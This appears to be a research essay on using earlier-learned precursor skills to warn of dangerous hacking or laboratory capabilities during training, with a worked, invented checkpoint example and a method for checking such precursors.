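OpenAI recently had warning of a dangerous skill in its model Astra before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had critical hacking capabilities, and paused some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold for such capabilities. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws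 in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The company therefore had at least 25 days between first expressing concern publicly and reaching its conclusion, and used them to strengthen safeguards. But Astra may have had the capability throughout that period, since the dates only mark changes in what OpenAI knew. If so, the warning came before Astra's release but after the model had acquired the capability.

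Outside testers, including government institutes, can test a closed model's checkpoints only if the developer provides them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

No one appears to have published a study that tracks a model's results on hacking, biological-weapons or autonomy tests across the checkpoints of a training run, though developers may have such records privately. The public evidence on learning order comes from copying, grammar, arithmetic and similar skills, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the second and third premises hold for dangerous capabilities.

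### Whether the order holds for the next model

Several results make the fourth premise plausible. Different model families reached absolute thresholds on simple tasks in similar orders, and a sequence of data mixtures recorded on a small Pythia model helped train a model about 170 times its size. Howe tested the premise more directly by fixing a forecasting rule in advance and using it to predict, for each run in new setups, a 300-step window in which the model would learn to copy. All ten runs of a wider network trained on less repetitive data learned to copy within their windows, as did nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

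The fixed window worked only because those changes barely affected the overall speed of learning. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap. Howe then switched to a forecast proportional to the precursor's date, which was right in all five runs at a new learning rate.

Companies also use existing models to predict what new ones will be able to do. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, developers identify comparable models as a reference class and outline the capabilities they anticipate. Anthropic has gone further and acted on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Such a forecast extrapolates the overall trend and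 needs no precursor skill, but testers can't use it to predict when in a training run a capability will appear.

Average agreement between models can mislead because developers change their data to improve particular skills. A company that wants its model to program better adds code, which could speed up the learning of hacking more than that of the chosen precursor. Suppose learning time is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency, as in the revised quanta theory, and that in the last model the precursor emerged at 200 billion tokens and the dangerous skill at 600 billion. If the new mixture has four times as much text relevant to the dangerous skill and the same amount for the precursor, the dangerous skill should emerge at 150 billion tokens, before the precursor. Any increase of more than threefold would reverse the order.

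If the easier skill were a true prerequisite for the dangerous one, the model would still have to learn it first, which would limit the damage. But the gap between them could become too short to give useful warning. Unlike an outsider, the developer can count the relevant text in the new mixture before training starts.

### Software exploitation and laboratory work

The four premises may not hold equally well for hacking and laboratory biology. Nobody has measured the order in which models learn the relevant skills across checkpoints, so the predictions here are inferred from the causes of learning order. Meta's tests distinguish formal knowledge, such as laboratory procedures and experimental design, from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed for bench work. People often pass on tacit knowledge in person, so much of it may never appear in text.

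| Skill | Text available | If frequency decides | If human difficulty decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in software | Abundant code, but far fewer complete attacks | Fairly soon after ordinary programming | Long after ordinary programming |
| Formal laboratory knowledge | Many textbooks and papers | Early, with other common scientific facts | After school and university science |
| Practical judgment at the bench | Scarce and partly unwritten | Late, or never from text alone | Before designing new experiments, since trainees first learn to follow a procedure |

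A tester who assumed that models find the same skills hard as people do would expect hacking to come long after ordinary programming, and might test for it too rarely. The same tester might assume that answering questions about practical laboratory problems is easier than designing experiments. But if models first learn the skills that appear most often in their training data, a model could learn to design experiments long before it could answer those questions, so testing it on them would give no warning.

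A model trained on a lot of code won't necessarily learn to hack early, because what matters is how often hacking skill itself improves the model's predictions. The finished models in Meta's report did well on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, but of 12 challenges that required a complete exploit of a compiled program, they solved only one or two easy ones. This comparison can't show which skill comes first, because answering multiple-choice questions is so different from finishing a long task. It suggests, though, that needing many steps can delay a skill even when text about its parts is common.

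Later training could widen the difference between the two fields. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit worked. An experiment takes time, materials and usually a person. Hacking ability could therefore rise quickly after pretraining, when a precursor measured on pretraining checkpoints would no longer give warning.

### Checking a proposed precursor

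Researchers could check a precursor before relying on it, using small models and a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill:

1. Choose the tests, the prompts and an absolute threshold for each skill before looking at any results.
2. Count the text relevant to each skill in the main corpus and in the late-phase mixture.
3. Train the model with several seeds, and test both skills at every checkpoint.
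4. Report the share of runs in which the precursor did not come first, and the shortest gap as well as the average.
5. Train some runs that can't learn the dangerous skill, and count how often the precursor appears anyway.

In an invented example, the precursor is repairing a flaw that the prompt describes, and the stand-in is finding an undescribed flaw in a practice program. The model trains on 1 trillion tokens of the main mixture, then on 50 billion tokens of selected data.

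| Invented count | Repairing a described flaw | Finding an undescribed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant tokens per million, main mixture | 40 | 10 |
| Relevant tokens per million, late phase | 40 | 1,000 |
| Total from the main mixture | 40 million | 10 million |
| Total from the late phase | 2 million | 50 million |

The researchers train on the main mixture with ten different seeds and save a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens. The gaps between the two skills are 180, 150, 140, 120, 110, 90, 70, 50, 0 and −20 billion tokens, an average of 89 billion. Two of the ten runs give no usable warning, because both skills appear at the same checkpoint in one and the order is reversed in the other.

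If the developer plans to test every 50 billion tokens and needs 30 billion to respond, the gap has to exceed 80 billion. The average gap does, but four of the ten runs fall short. Testing every 10 billion tokens lowers the requirement to 40 billion, which gives enough warning in two of those four. No testing schedule would give enough warning in the other two, because their gaps are no longer than the 30 billion tokens needed to respond.

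Ten runs also leave the failure rate very uncertain. With two failures in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Even with no failures, it could be as high as 26 percent. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs fail, the researchers would need about 300 runs with no failures.

The change in training data could also shorten the warning. Text relevant to finding undescribed flaws is 100 times as common in the late phase as in the main mixture. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a gap of 100 billion tokens between the precursor and the dangerous skill shrinks to 1 billion once the data change. A run in which the precursor appeared just before the switch could acquire the dangerous skill well before the next test. The researchers should therefore repeat the check with runs that switch to the late mixture soon after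 the precursor appears, and test those runs every few hundred million tokens.
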